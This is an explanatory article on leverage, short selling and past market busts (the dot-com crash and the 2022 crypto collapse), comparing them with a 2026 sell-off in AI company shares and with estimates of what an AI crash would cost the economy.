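Investors who buy on margin borrow from their broker, with the shares as collateral. US investors owed about $1.18 trillion on such loans in October 2025, 45% more than a year earlier. That was a record in dollars but less than 2% of the value of all US shares. Margin debt was also below 2% of that value in March 2000.

Margin loans can force sales in a falling market, as loans against tokens did in crypto. A US investor who buys a $100 share with $50 of borrowed money will usually have to add money if the share falls to about $67, or the broker will sell it.

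South Korean investors' margin loans, taken out to buy shares, reached a record of more than 26 trillion won (about $18 billion) in November 2025 and passed 30 trillion won early in 2026. Korean brokers commonly require collateral worth at least 140% of the loan, so someone who borrowed half the price of a share reaches that minimum after the share falls 30%. The KOSPI fell 44% in the summer of 2026. An investor who had borrowed half the price of a fund tracking the index would have lost 88% of their own money by the low, unless the broker sold their holding sooner.

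Leveraged funds do the borrowing on the investor's behalf. A typical one promises twice the daily return of an index or a single share. In 2025, a Hong Kong fund company launched such funds for Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two companies that dominate the KOSPI. To keep its promise, a leveraged fund has to trade every day. If it has assets *A* and promises *L* times a share's daily return *r*, it must buy

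*L* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*

Suppose a fund with $1 billion promises double the return, so it holds $2 billion of shares. If the shares fall 10%, they are worth $1.8 billion and the fund has $800 million left. It now needs only $1.6 billion of shares, so it sells $200 million of them. The formula gives a negative number for a fall, which means selling. A fund that bets against the shares also sells when they fall. With $1 billion and *L* at −1, it sells $200 million after a 10% fall, because its short position has become too small.

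These trades make large moves slightly larger, though the effect is probably small for a company as heavily traded as Nvidia. They also hurt the funds' own investors when prices swing. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November 2026, rose 31.48% on the next trading day and fell 5.86% the day after. The shares gained about 6% over the three days, but a fund that exactly doubled each day's return would have gained less than 4%, before fees.

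### Which AI companies can investors bet against?

Large AI companies are easy to short. Index funds and other institutions own huge numbers of Nvidia shares and lend them for very low fees. In 2025 short sellers had sold short only about 1% of the company's shares, so a shortage of shares to borrow can't explain its price. Pessimists could have bet against Nvidia much more heavily but chose not to.

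Informed investors had reason to be nervous about shorting. An investor who shorted $100 of Nvidia shares at the close on 20 November 2026, with the minimum deposit of $50, lost more than $31 on the next trading day, and the broker would have demanded about $21 more. The shares jumped because the board reinstated Jensen Huang. A short seller could have forecast demand for chips perfectly and still not foreseen that decision.

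Private companies are harder to short than listed ones. Nobody can borrow OpenAI shares in an ordinary brokerage account, and the company restricts who may sell its shares and to whom. Investors who thought its $852 billion valuation was twice what it should be could decline to invest. They could also short a listed company with close ties to OpenAI, such as Oracle or SoftBank, but that company's shares might rise for other reasons. The most optimistic investors therefore have a lot of influence on the valuations of private AI developers, much as they did on Palm's share price.

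Insiders at private companies can sell shares only when the company arranges it. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. This is weak evidence that they thought the price was too high, since anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to sell some. Huang's sale of more than $1 billion of Nvidia shares between June and October 2025 is also weak evidence. He sold under a plan set in advance, the shares were less than 1% of his stake, and Nvidia's price kept rising for much of the following year.

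Lock-ups have mattered for newly listed AI companies. CoreWeave's shares fell by about a third in the two days before its main lock-up ended in August 2025. The company had just reported a larger loss than analysts expected, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from fear of insider sales.

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 gave pessimists a direct way to bet against a leading AI developer. The public bought about 6% of the company, close to the 5% of Palm that 3Com sold, but those shares were worth more than $90 billion, while Palm's were worth at most $2.5 billion. Anthropic's shares should therefore be much easier to borrow once the institutions that bought them are willing to lend.

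## How did the earlier bubbles burst, and does the 2026 sell-off resemble them?

Interest rates rose before the dot-com crash and during the crypto crash, but companies mostly failed when they needed cash and couldn't get it. Internet companies couldn't sell more shares, telecoms companies couldn't borrow more, and crypto lenders couldn't pay all the customers who wanted their tokens back. In autumn 2026 several large technology shares fell about as far as they had in 2000, but the market as a whole fell much less. The Nasdaq Composite was down 12% on 4 December, 59 days after its record high. It had lost more than a quarter by the same point after its March 2000 peak, and Bitcoin had lost about 40% by that point after its 2021 peak.

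### Internet companies run out of cash

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its benchmark interest rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. In theory this should have hurt internet shares more than most, because the profits investors hoped for were many years away. If the discount rate goes from 8% to 9%, $100 due in two years loses about 2% of its present value, while $100 due in twenty years loses 17%. But the Nasdaq rose almost 90% after the first increase, so interest rates don't explain why it started falling in March 2000 rather than the previous summer.

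Several pieces of bad news came in the five weeks after the peak. On 20 March the software company MicroStrategy announced that it had overstated its profits, and its shares fell 62% in a day. The Nasdaq fell almost 8% on 3 April, when a judge ruled that Microsoft had broken competition law, and nearly 10% on 14 April, after a report of higher inflation. None of this news seems important enough to explain why the index lost a third of its value.

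Jack Willoughby's *Burning Up*, published in *Barron's* on 20 March, gave investors a better reason to sell. It estimated that 51 of the 207 internet companies it covered would run out of cash within a year. It divided each company's cash by the amount the company used each month, so a company with $60 million that used $10 million a month had six months left.

Companies in that position had always been able to sell more shares, but a crash makes this much harder. Suppose a company has 20 million shares and needs $50 million. At $100 a share, it sells half a million new shares, and the existing owners give up about 2% of the company. At $5 a share, it has to sell 10 million, and the existing owners give up a third. New investors may refuse even then, since the money would last only five months.

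In December 2000, the online toy shop eToys warned that its Christmas-quarter sales would be $120 million to $130 million, little more than half of what it had expected, and that its cash would last only until the end of March. It filed for bankruptcy in early March. Private companies couldn't count on raising cash through an IPO. By Ritter's count, US IPOs fell from 380 in 2000 to about 80 in 2001.

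The failures also hurt healthier companies, because internet start-ups had spent much of their investors' money on one another's services. Yahoo sold advertising to many of these start-ups, and its revenue fell 35% in 2001.

### Telecoms debts and false accounts

Telecoms companies lasted longer because they had raised more money, but they had to pay interest on most of it. Many had planned to borrow again to finish their networks. When lenders refused, the companies stopped ordering equipment, and equipment makers' sales collapsed with little warning. Cisco's revenue in the quarter to October 2000 was 66% higher than a year earlier. Two quarters later it was lower than a year earlier, and Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of parts and equipment it no longer expected to use or sell.

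The surplus cables remained after their owners went bankrupt. A carrier that came out of bankruptcy had shed much of its debt, so it could charge less than competitors that were still paying theirs. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt.

Some companies hid their problems with false accounts. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls, an ordinary running cost. In June 2002 it admitted recording $3.8 billion of such costs as capital expenditure over five quarters. A running cost of $100 reduces that year's profit by $100, but the same $100 recorded as equipment that will last ten years reduces it by only $10. In July WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history. Another carrier, Qwest, later withdrew about $950 million of revenue that it had recorded from swapping network capacity with other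 carriers.

These scandals came more than two years after the Nasdaq's peak, so they didn't start the crash. But they made it harder to tell which shares were cheap, because a price-earnings ratio is useless if the earnings are invented. Between mid-March and 23 July 2002 the S&P 500 lost almost a third of its value, though fear of war and a weak economy presumably contributed too.

### The rallies on the way down

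The Nasdaq Composite had three large rallies as it fell between March 2000 and October 2002, and after each one it dropped below its previous low.

| Start of rally | End of rally | Gain | Fall from the end of the rally to the next major low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2000: 3,165 | 17 July 2000: 4,275 | 35% | 62% |
| 4 April 2001: 1,639 | 22 May 2001: 2,314 | 41% | 38% |
| 21 September 2001: 1,423 | 4 January 2002: 2,059 | 45% | 46% |

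The Nasdaq's largest one-day gain also came during this crash. On 3 January 2001, the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut interest rates and the index rose 14.17%. It then lost another 57% before reaching its low. Bitcoin had a similar false recovery in 2022, rising by about a third between late January and late March.

A big rally isn't a sign of further falls, though. The Nasdaq's 12% gain on 9 April 2025 was the start of a real recovery. Prices move a lot in both directions when investors are frightened.

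### The run on Terra

The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates during the crypto crash, from close to zero in March 2022 to more than 4% by December. Bitcoin had already lost nearly half its value by the first week of May, before any large crypto company had failed. Then TerraUSD, a stablecoin whose holders could earn almost 20% through the lending program Anchor, lost its fixed price.

TerraUSD relied on a second token called Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for $1 worth of newly created Luna, whatever the price of Luna was. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy it, exchange it and sell the Luna for a profit of two cents. These purchases were supposed to bring TerraUSD back to a dollar. The number of new tokens each exchange created was

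new Luna tokens = dollars of TerraUSD exchanged ÷ price of Luna

At the start of May, Luna traded at about $80, so exchanging $1 billion of TerraUSD for Luna would create 12.5 million tokens, a small addition to the roughly 350 million in circulation. At $1, the same exchange would create a billion tokens, and at one cent, 100 billion. Traders sold the new tokens immediately, which lowered Luna's price and made the next exchange create even more. Once all the Luna was worth less than the roughly $18 billion of TerraUSD, it could no longer cover every TerraUSD holder's claim. By 13 May there were more than six trillion Luna tokens, and they were practically worthless.

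Jiageng Liu, Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar reconstructed these events from the public ledger and exchange records in *Anatomy of a Run* (2023). They found that a few large holders reduced their positions on 7 May and other large holders followed, when people already doubted that the system could keep paying such high interest. Anyone could watch the withdrawals on the ledger, which made the run faster. Liu, Makarov and Schoar think it unlikely that a single trader who stood to gain from the collapse caused it, though many people had blamed such an attack.

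Wealthier investors left first and lost much less than poorer ones. This is stronger evidence than most bank runs provide, because the ledger records every withdrawal and economists rarely see that for a bank. However, the ledger shows addresses, not people, so some investors who appeared small may have been rich. It also can't show what sellers intended.

### From Terra to FTX

The collapse affected Bitcoin directly. Terra's backers had built up a reserve of about 80,000 bitcoins to defend TerraUSD, and they spent nearly all of it in a few days. Bitcoin briefly fell below $27,000 on 12 May.

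Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund based in Singapore, had bought about $200 million of Luna earlier in the year. It had also borrowed from most of the large crypto lenders. When its investments fell, it couldn't provide the extra collateral the lenders wanted. A court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation on 27 June, and its creditors claimed about $3.5 billion. One of them was Voyager, a company that held customers' tokens and had lent Three Arrows more than $650 million. Voyager filed for bankruptcy about a week later.

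Celsius had a different weakness. Its customers could ask for their tokens back at any time, but it had lent many of those tokens out or committed them to uses it couldn't quickly end. For example, it held a large amount of ether in a form that nobody could convert back to ordinary ether until a later upgrade of the Ethereum network. After Terra failed, many customers tried to withdraw their tokens. Celsius stopped all withdrawals on 12 June and filed for bankruptcy a month later, about $1.2 billion short of what it owed.

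Celsius froze withdrawals before the public knew that the hedge fund Three Arrows was in trouble, and Three Arrows owed it comparatively little. The fund's failure therefore didn't bring down Celsius. Terra's collapse and falling prices had weakened both companies, and the Celsius freeze then made the crisis worse by giving customers of other lenders a reason to withdraw. By 18 June Bitcoin was below $18,000.

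The losses also reached Alameda, the trading firm that shared an owner with FTX. In June its lenders asked for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that it repaid them with FTX customers' money. Both companies looked strong from the outside that summer, and FTX offered to rescue weaker competitors. Concealing the losses is probably the main reason for the five-month gap between the June and November failures.

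On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's assets consisted largely of FTX's own token, FTT. Four days later the head of Binance, a larger exchange that owned a lot of FTT, said Binance would sell its tokens. FTT's price dropped, and FTX's customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days. FTX could not pay them all because it had not kept their deposits and was missing about $8 billion. It stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy three days later. The lender BlockFi, which FTX had propped up in the summer, failed later that month.

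Terra's failure exposed the shortfall in FTX's accounts but did not cause it. The collapse led lenders to demand repayment from Alameda, which paid them with FTX customers' money.

### The AI sell-off from June to December 2026

AI shares first weakened in early June. *Chip stocks fall after extended rally* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that shares in companies including Broadcom and Micron fell on 4 June. Five days later the S&P 500 went from a 1% gain to a 2.3% loss within a few hours, according to the Associated Press's *Another sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The index had set a record only a week before.

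The fall on 23 June was larger and started in South Korea, where the KOSPI lost nearly 10% in a day. ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026) reported that Micron and the storage company Sandisk were each down more than 10% that afternoon. Some analysts thought investors were just taking profits, which is plausible, since Micron was still up 277% for the year and Sandisk 735%.

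US shares recovered after July, but fewer companies took part. On 6 October, when the Nasdaq Composite set a record, 61 companies on the exchange reached new highs and 182 reached new lows, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was about 5% below its August peak.

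The Nasdaq Composite was in a correction by 5 November. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal that raised national-security questions, and that the company's shares fell that morning. The worst day was 20 November, when the S&P 500 lost 3.7% and the Nasdaq 5.28%.

Huang's return on 23 November reversed the fall in prices. The Nasdaq rose 6.51% that day, and Nvidia had its largest one-day percentage gain since 2003, according to Xinhua's *Huang's Nvidia return lifts markets, raises governance concerns* (2026). *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described the S&P 500's weekly gain as its largest in more than a year. Nearly all of the Nasdaq's gain that week came on the Monday. Even after that week's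 gains, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

| 2026 | Nasdaq Composite at the close | Below the 6 October record |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 22,617.73 | 18.1% |
| 27 November | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| 1 December | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

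From 20 November to 1 December the index rose almost 10%, much less than in any of the three dot-com rallies. On 4 December it lost most of its gains since 27 November. Xinhua reported that Oracle, which rents data-centre capacity to OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. CoreWeave was down 12% with an hour of trading left, according to the Associated Press.

### What caused the 2026 falls?

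Doubts about the returns on AI spending are the only cause that was present throughout. In June Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reported a Bain survey of 951 large companies whose savings from AI were well below what they had projected. Most planned to spend more anyway, which helps AI suppliers in the short run, but the spending may not last if the savings never come. On 4 December the news about OpenAI's revenue raised the same doubts. Technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8% that day while most other shares held up better, as one would expect if investors were worried about AI rather than the whole economy.

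Interest rates are a less convincing explanation for the autumn sell-off. They were high and investors expected them to go higher, which probably contributed to the weakness in June. But Xinhua put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at about 5.3% on 6 October, when AI shares peaked, and by 4 December it had fallen to 5.02%. If that yield had been the main cause, AI shares should have risen. Expectations for the central bank's rate did go up, though, and in early December traders saw an increase that month as almost certain.

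Credit can tighten for AI companies even when government yields fall, because lenders can still charge them more. The ECB had found lenders doing this with hyperscalers' long-term bonds, and Bomey lists tighter credit among the reasons for the November falls. It would matter most to companies that borrow heavily, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and their shares did fall sharply. But investors would also sell those shares first if they expected less demand for computing, so we can't tell from the falls which worry was stronger.

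Bomey also mentions the midterm elections of 3 November, in which voters strongly backed moratoriums on new data centres. A moratorium could reduce Nvidia's sales, because there would be fewer new data centres to put its chips in. It could also make existing data centres more valuable by limiting competition. The votes can't have started the fall, because the Nasdaq-100 was already in a correction the day before the election.

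The Nasdaq was in a correction before Huang resigned, too. Nvidia's gain on his return gives a rough idea of how much of its fall his absence had caused. The stock was 47.5% below its peak on 20 November and 31% below it after gaining 31.48% on the next trading day, which recovered about a third of the loss. The other two-thirds needs a different explanation, and some of the gain may have been an ordinary rebound after a very bad week.

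Huang's return also lifted other companies' shares. Nvidia was worth about $3.15 trillion on 20 November. If that was 8% of the Nasdaq Composite, Nvidia's gain added about 2.5 percentage points to the index, and other companies added the remaining four. Investors evidently thought trouble at Nvidia could hurt the companies it funds and supplies. James St. Aubin, an investment manager quoted by Xinhua, pointed out that Huang's return didn't resolve whether AI spending would pay off.

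Politics added to the uncertainty. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that the board had rejected Huang's offer to return only days earlier, then changed its mind, apparently at President Trump's urging. Congressional committees continued to investigate how some of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China.

The reported accounting inquiry could become more serious than Huang's absence. News of it helped push Nvidia's shares down on 20 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* said the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia was expected to miss that day's deadline for filing its quarterly report. A late report means investors have to wait for detailed accounts from the company on which much of the AI investment wave depends,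 but it isn't evidence of fraud.

### Mackintosh's comparison with 2000

In the *Wall Street Journal* on 22 November 2026, Mackintosh compared how far seven technology companies had fallen from their highs in 2000 and in 2026, and found the two sell-offs remarkably alike.

| Company | From its high to the end of 2000 | From its high to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
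| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |
| Average | −52% | −51% |

The average losses are almost identical, but the seven companies were typical of the Nasdaq only in 2000. By the end of that year the Nasdaq Composite had lost 51% from its peak, about as much as the seven, but by 20 November 2026 it had lost only 18%. Five of the seven make chips or data storage. The list leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which were already large in 2000 and fell further than most of the seven in that crash, Microsoft by more than 60% and Amazon by about 85%.

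Mackintosh chose companies that still exist, so the list also leaves out those that went bankrupt after 2000. That makes the earlier crash look milder than it was.

His comparison fits the S&P 500 better. The index had fallen almost 15% from its high by the end of 2000 and 12% by late November 2026. In both years investors moved money into other sectors, which limited the index's fall.

The dates are another problem. Qualcomm peaked in January 2000, Cisco in March and Intel at the end of August, so the first column mixes falls that took four months with one that took a year. Nvidia's 2026 fall took 45 days, but a faster fall isn't necessarily a worse one. Mackintosh's figures, which show Nvidia down 48% from its peak, stop on the last trading day before its record rebound. Two trading days later it was down about 35%.

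The end of 2000 is also an arbitrary place to stop measuring. Oracle's shares had fallen 37% by then and more than 80% by their 2002 low. Anyone who had compared the fall with an earlier crash at the end of 2000 would have thought the worst was over.

How much a share rose before it fell also matters. Micron fell 53% in 2026, but it had risen so much beforehand that its price was still at least 77% higher than at the start of the year. When it fell 63% in 2000, its price dropped to slightly below where it had started that year.

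### Strong profits and no recession

Profits were a stronger reason to buy AI shares in 2026 than they had been to buy technology shares in 2000. Analysts expected technology companies' third-quarter profits to be 66.5% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. Nvidia's revenue doubled to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November, and its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

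If Nvidia earned that much every quarter, its market value on 20 November was only about 12 times its annual profit. Cisco, after falling 52% by the end of 2000, still traded at about 100 times its latest full-year profit. Buyers can therefore face very different risks after the same percentage fall. Cisco's profit had to grow extraordinarily to justify even the lower price, while Nvidia's only had to stay roughly the same, assuming its accounts were right.

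Current profits are a poor guide to next year's, though. Cisco's revenue was still growing 66% a year when its shares were already well below their peak, but six months later revenue was shrinking. Chipmakers face the same risk because their customers can quickly cancel new data centres. A price of 12 times profit suggests that many investors expected a similar downturn.

Mackintosh says the recession after the dot-com peak is a big difference from 2026, because it hurt companies outside technology and led to another deep sell-off in 2001. But that recession began a year after the peak, and the AI sell-off had lasted only two months by 4 December. The US unemployment rate was 4% in November, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added. Xinhua reported on 1 December that manufacturing had expanded for eleven months in a row.

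AI developers could also still raise money. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on a day when the Nasdaq was already in a correction, which would have been nearly impossible for a loss-making internet company in 2001. By 4 December no large AI developer or hyperscaler had failed. A struggling AI company would probably fail more slowly than FTX did, because most of its investors hold shares or long-term bonds and can't demand their money back within days.

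Inflation put the Federal Reserve in a more difficult position in December 2026 than in January 2001. In 2001 it cut its rate eleven times, from 6.5% to 1.75%. In early December 2026 investors expected it to raise rates within days and twice more in 2027. It had also kept raising rates during the crypto crash. Lower rates might not have helped AI shares much anyway, since the 2001 cuts didn't stop the Nasdaq from losing more than half its remaining value.

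## What did the busts cost, and what did they leave behind?

The dot-com bust contributed to a mild recession in the United States and a long slump in employment. The crypto bust cost savers and lenders billions of dollars and helped bring down two American banks, but it had little effect on the wider economy. In most published scenarios, an AI crash reduces output by roughly 1% to 2%. Some economists argue that a bubble can be worth its cost because it pays for cables, companies and experiments that cautious investors would refuse to fund. This argument fits the dot-com boom fairly well but the crypto boom poorly.

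### Jobs and bonds after the dot-com bust

US shares lost about $7 trillion of market value between March 2000 and October 2002, roughly 70% of what the country produced in a year. Households' total wealth fell much less, because house prices kept rising. Output fell by less than 1% in the 2001 recession, and consumer spending kept growing. The damage came mostly from companies that had bought too much equipment and stopped buying more.

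Employment took far longer to recover. By August 2003 the United States had about 2.7 million fewer jobs than in early 2001. Unemployment rose from 4.3% at the start of the recession to 6.3% in June 2003. Telecoms companies and their suppliers cut roughly half a million jobs. The attacks of 11 September 2001 added to the job losses by hurting airlines and hotels.

Companies worldwide defaulted on more than $160 billion of bonds in 2002, then a record, and telecoms companies accounted for about half. WorldCom's bondholders eventually got back about 36 cents on the dollar. Yet only 11 US banks failed that year, none of them large. Shareholders had taken the biggest losses, and pension funds, insurers and mutual funds owned most of the bonds. Banks had also sold parts of their telecoms loans to one another, and their mortgage business was doing well.

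Some economists attribute part of the 2008 financial crisis to the dot-com bust. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 1% by 2003, and cheap mortgages helped push up house prices. But house prices also soared in Britain and Australia, where central banks kept rates much higher, so low rates can't be the whole explanation.

### Why the economy barely noticed the crypto bust

The market value of all crypto tokens fell by about $2.2 trillion in a year, but much of that was never money people had put in. Someone who bought a bitcoin for $1,000 in early 2017 and held it until the price fell to $15,500 had lost only a paper profit. Someone who bought at $60,000 had lost real money, but that money had gone to the seller.

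Customers of failed crypto companies did worse than the official recovery rates suggest. FTX's bankruptcy court valued claims in dollars on the filing date, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. Most customers later received about 119% of their claims, or roughly $20,000 for each bitcoin, but a bitcoin cost about $95,000 when the payments began in February 2025. FTX could pay this much partly because its administrators sold its stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion in 2024. It had bought the stake for $500 million during the boom. Celsius had no similar windfall, and its customers had recovered only about 65% of their claims by late 2025.

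The losses reached ordinary banks through deposits. Silvergate, a bank in California, held money for crypto exchanges and investors. They withdrew about $8 billion, or two-thirds of their deposits, in the last three months of 2022. To pay them, Silvergate sold bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose, and it lost about $1 billion that quarter. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it would close, and it repaid its depositors in full.

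Signature, a New York bank with about $110 billion of assets, got only about a fifth of its deposits from crypto clients. On 10 March regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, which mainly served start-ups, and Signature's customers withdrew more than $18 billion that day. Regulators closed Signature two days later, and the government guaranteed all its deposits. Regulators expected the failure to cost the deposit insurance fund about $2.5 billion. Crypto explains Silvergate's failure much better than Signature's, which had more to do with large uninsured deposits and rising interest rates. The bank failures also hurt crypto. The stablecoin USDC briefly traded below 90 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank.

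The crypto bust did little damage to the wider economy because few lenders outside crypto had accepted tokens as collateral, and hardly any ordinary companies depended on tokens for sales or funding. In January 2023, two months after FTX failed, US unemployment was 3.4%, the lowest since 1969.

### What would an AI crash cost?

In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, published in *The Economist* the best-known estimate of what a crash as large as the dot-com one would cost. The blog post *anais do capitalismo mais que tardio 31* (2025) quotes the main figures. American households would lose more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. US consumer spending growth would fall by 3.5 percentage points and output growth by two points, before counting any fall in investment. The combined $35 trillion is five times the loss after 2000 in dollars,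 but less than twice as large as a share of the US economy.

Other estimates are smaller because they define a "dot-com-sized" fall differently. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* put the loss at 8% of American households' net worth, or about $14 trillion, and the cut in spending at 1.6% of GDP. The Econbrowser post *What If?* applied the 26% drop from the earlier bust to about $51 trillion of household shares and mutual funds, for a loss of about $13 trillion. Gopinath's total is about half the value of all US shares at the time.

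Gopinath and *The Economist* get from wealth to spending in much the same way. Their figures both imply that

fall in yearly spending = wealth lost × about 0.035

A household that loses $100,000 spends $3,500 less a year. This rule predicts a fall in spending of nearly 2.5% of GDP after 2000, but spending grew, helped by tax cuts, lower interest rates and rising house prices. A government facing an AI crash might be less able to support spending. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that rising public debt was reducing governments' ability to respond to shocks, and inflation made it harder for central banks to cut rates.

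The damage also depends on who owns the shares. *When it all comes crashing down* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans owned shares, and warns that they stand to lose much of what they invested. But the richest tenth of US households own almost nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most families would lose little directly. They would suffer more if wealthy people cut their spending and employers responded by cutting jobs.

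Three newer scenarios include lower investment as well as lower share prices. In the IMF's October 2026 version, AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected, and investors lose confidence. US investment and Asian exports fall, shares crash and the dollar weakens. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) reported that this would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) put the loss at 1.1% of world output by 2028, and 1.8% of US output. The two world figures don't quite fit together, even allowing for the first measuring growth in a single year and the second the level of output. The IMF did not say how likely the scenario was.

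An OECD scenario combined a further fall in share prices with high energy prices. *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (The News International, 2026) gave the effect on world growth in each year, and *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (冯, 2026) described the assumptions. 冯 also described a separate scenario by Bloomberg's Ana Galvao, which would cost the world about $1.6 trillion in its first year.

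| Scenario | Main assumptions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Shares fall as much as in the dot-com crash; investment doesn't change | US growth 2 points lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | Investors lose confidence in AI; US investment, Asian exports and shares all fall | World growth in 2028 up to 1.3 points lower, according to 凤凰网 |
| OECD, December 2026 | Shares fall further worldwide, investors demand more for taking risks, energy stays expensive | World growth 0.7 points lower in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028 |
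| Bloomberg, December 2026 | US shares fall 20%, borrowing costs rise for companies, data-centre investment pauses | World output 1.3% lower in the first year; US growth close to zero |

The OECD's figure doesn't measure the effect of an AI crash alone, because part of it comes from oil and gas. None of the world estimates looks extreme compared with the dot-com bust. World growth fell by more than two percentage points between 2000 and 2001, though the crash was only part of the reason.

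Lower investment would hurt some countries much more than others. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist cited by 凤凰网, expected US spending on data centres and related infrastructure to average 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032. If that spending fell by half and half of the lost purchases were imports, US output would drop by 0.9% directly, and chipmaking countries would lose the other half of the sales. South Korea would be heavily exposed, since its exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

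*After the AI Crash* (2026) argues that an AI crash could look more like 2008 than 2000, because the economy relies on AI investment and its financing is opaque. The concern is reasonable. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to provide $105 billion towards a single OpenAI data centre, on top of its stake in OpenAI. But the bad loans in 2008 were mortgages, which banks owned in huge quantities and had often financed with money they had to repay within days. Banks have much less direct exposure to AI, and much of the AI debt is in long-term bonds. A crash like 2008 would probably require large hidden losses at banks or at funds that borrow from them.

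### What had spread by early December 2026?

凤凰网 reported that by October bonds of companies such as CoreWeave had fallen along with chip shares, and two Australian data-centre companies had paused their IPOs because of market volatility. Anthropic's IPO still went ahead a month later.

The economy was still doing well. The Bank of England judged on 26 November that the effects on other markets had been limited and that AI investment was supporting world growth. On 4 December the OECD raised its forecasts and now expected growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The IMF's October forecast was similar, though it assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026).

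These forecasts are only limited reassurance, because a stock market can fall long before unemployment rises. In December 2000, nine months after the Nasdaq's peak, US unemployment was still 3.9%. The OECD also noted that households had kept spending partly by using up their savings, which leaves them less to fall back on in a crash.

### Can a bubble be productive?

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies the history of technology, made the best-known case that booms leave something useful behind. Her *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five technological revolutions since 1771, including railways and mass production. In her account, investors first put too much money into each new technology and build its infrastructure. After a crash, governments write better rules, companies learn to use what the boom left behind, and a long period of widely shared growth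 follows.

The internet age doesn't fit the second half of this pattern very well. Output per hour in the United States grew almost 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, then about 1.5% a year until 2019. Perez explains this by arguing that the 2008 crisis was a second crash and that governments never made the reforms a golden age needs. That may be right, but the theory is hard to test if the golden age can come decades late, especially with only five cases.

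William Janeway, a venture capitalist who also teaches economics, makes a narrower claim in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012). He argues that investors who care only about profit will build too little, because an inventor or network builder captures only part of the benefit. A bubble can make up for this by giving investors unrealistic hopes. He thinks it is likely to do more good than harm if people speculate on something useful and the losses stay with shareholders instead of spreading through the banks. The housing bubble before 2008 failed the second condition because its losses spread through the banks, and it arguably failed the first as well.

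William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, supplied some evidence for the first step of Janeway's argument. He estimated in 2004 that US innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that consumers received most of the rest. Investors can therefore lose money on a technology that makes society richer. But that figure is an average for useful innovations, and a cable that nobody uses doesn't benefit consumers.

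### Surviving dot-coms and cheap fibre

Many internet companies survived the bust, despite well-known failures such as Pets.com and Webvan. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2007) found that dot-coms survived at least as often as companies in other young industries. According to a summary on CIOindex, 48% of a random sample of companies that sought venture capital in 1999 lasted five years. Of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses, 55% were still active two years after the Nasdaq's low.

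skirchner (2006), in *bubble revisionism*, reported that about 20% of dot-coms failed each year, much like early carmakers. A steady 20% would leave only a third of them after five years, and a 48% survival rate works out at about 14% a year, so the higher figure may describe only the worst years.

Survival is a modest standard, since a company with two employees and a website counts the same as Amazon. Survival also didn't get investors their money back. Still, the finding matters because many of the survivors were small. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller think the belief in getting big fast drew money towards a few huge bets and away from small businesses that could have made a profit. Kirsch told the Smith School (2006) that there may have been too few dot-coms rather than too many. In groceries, for example, Webvan expanded across the country and failed, while FreshDirect worked on its supply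 chain in New York before trying to expand, as strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes.

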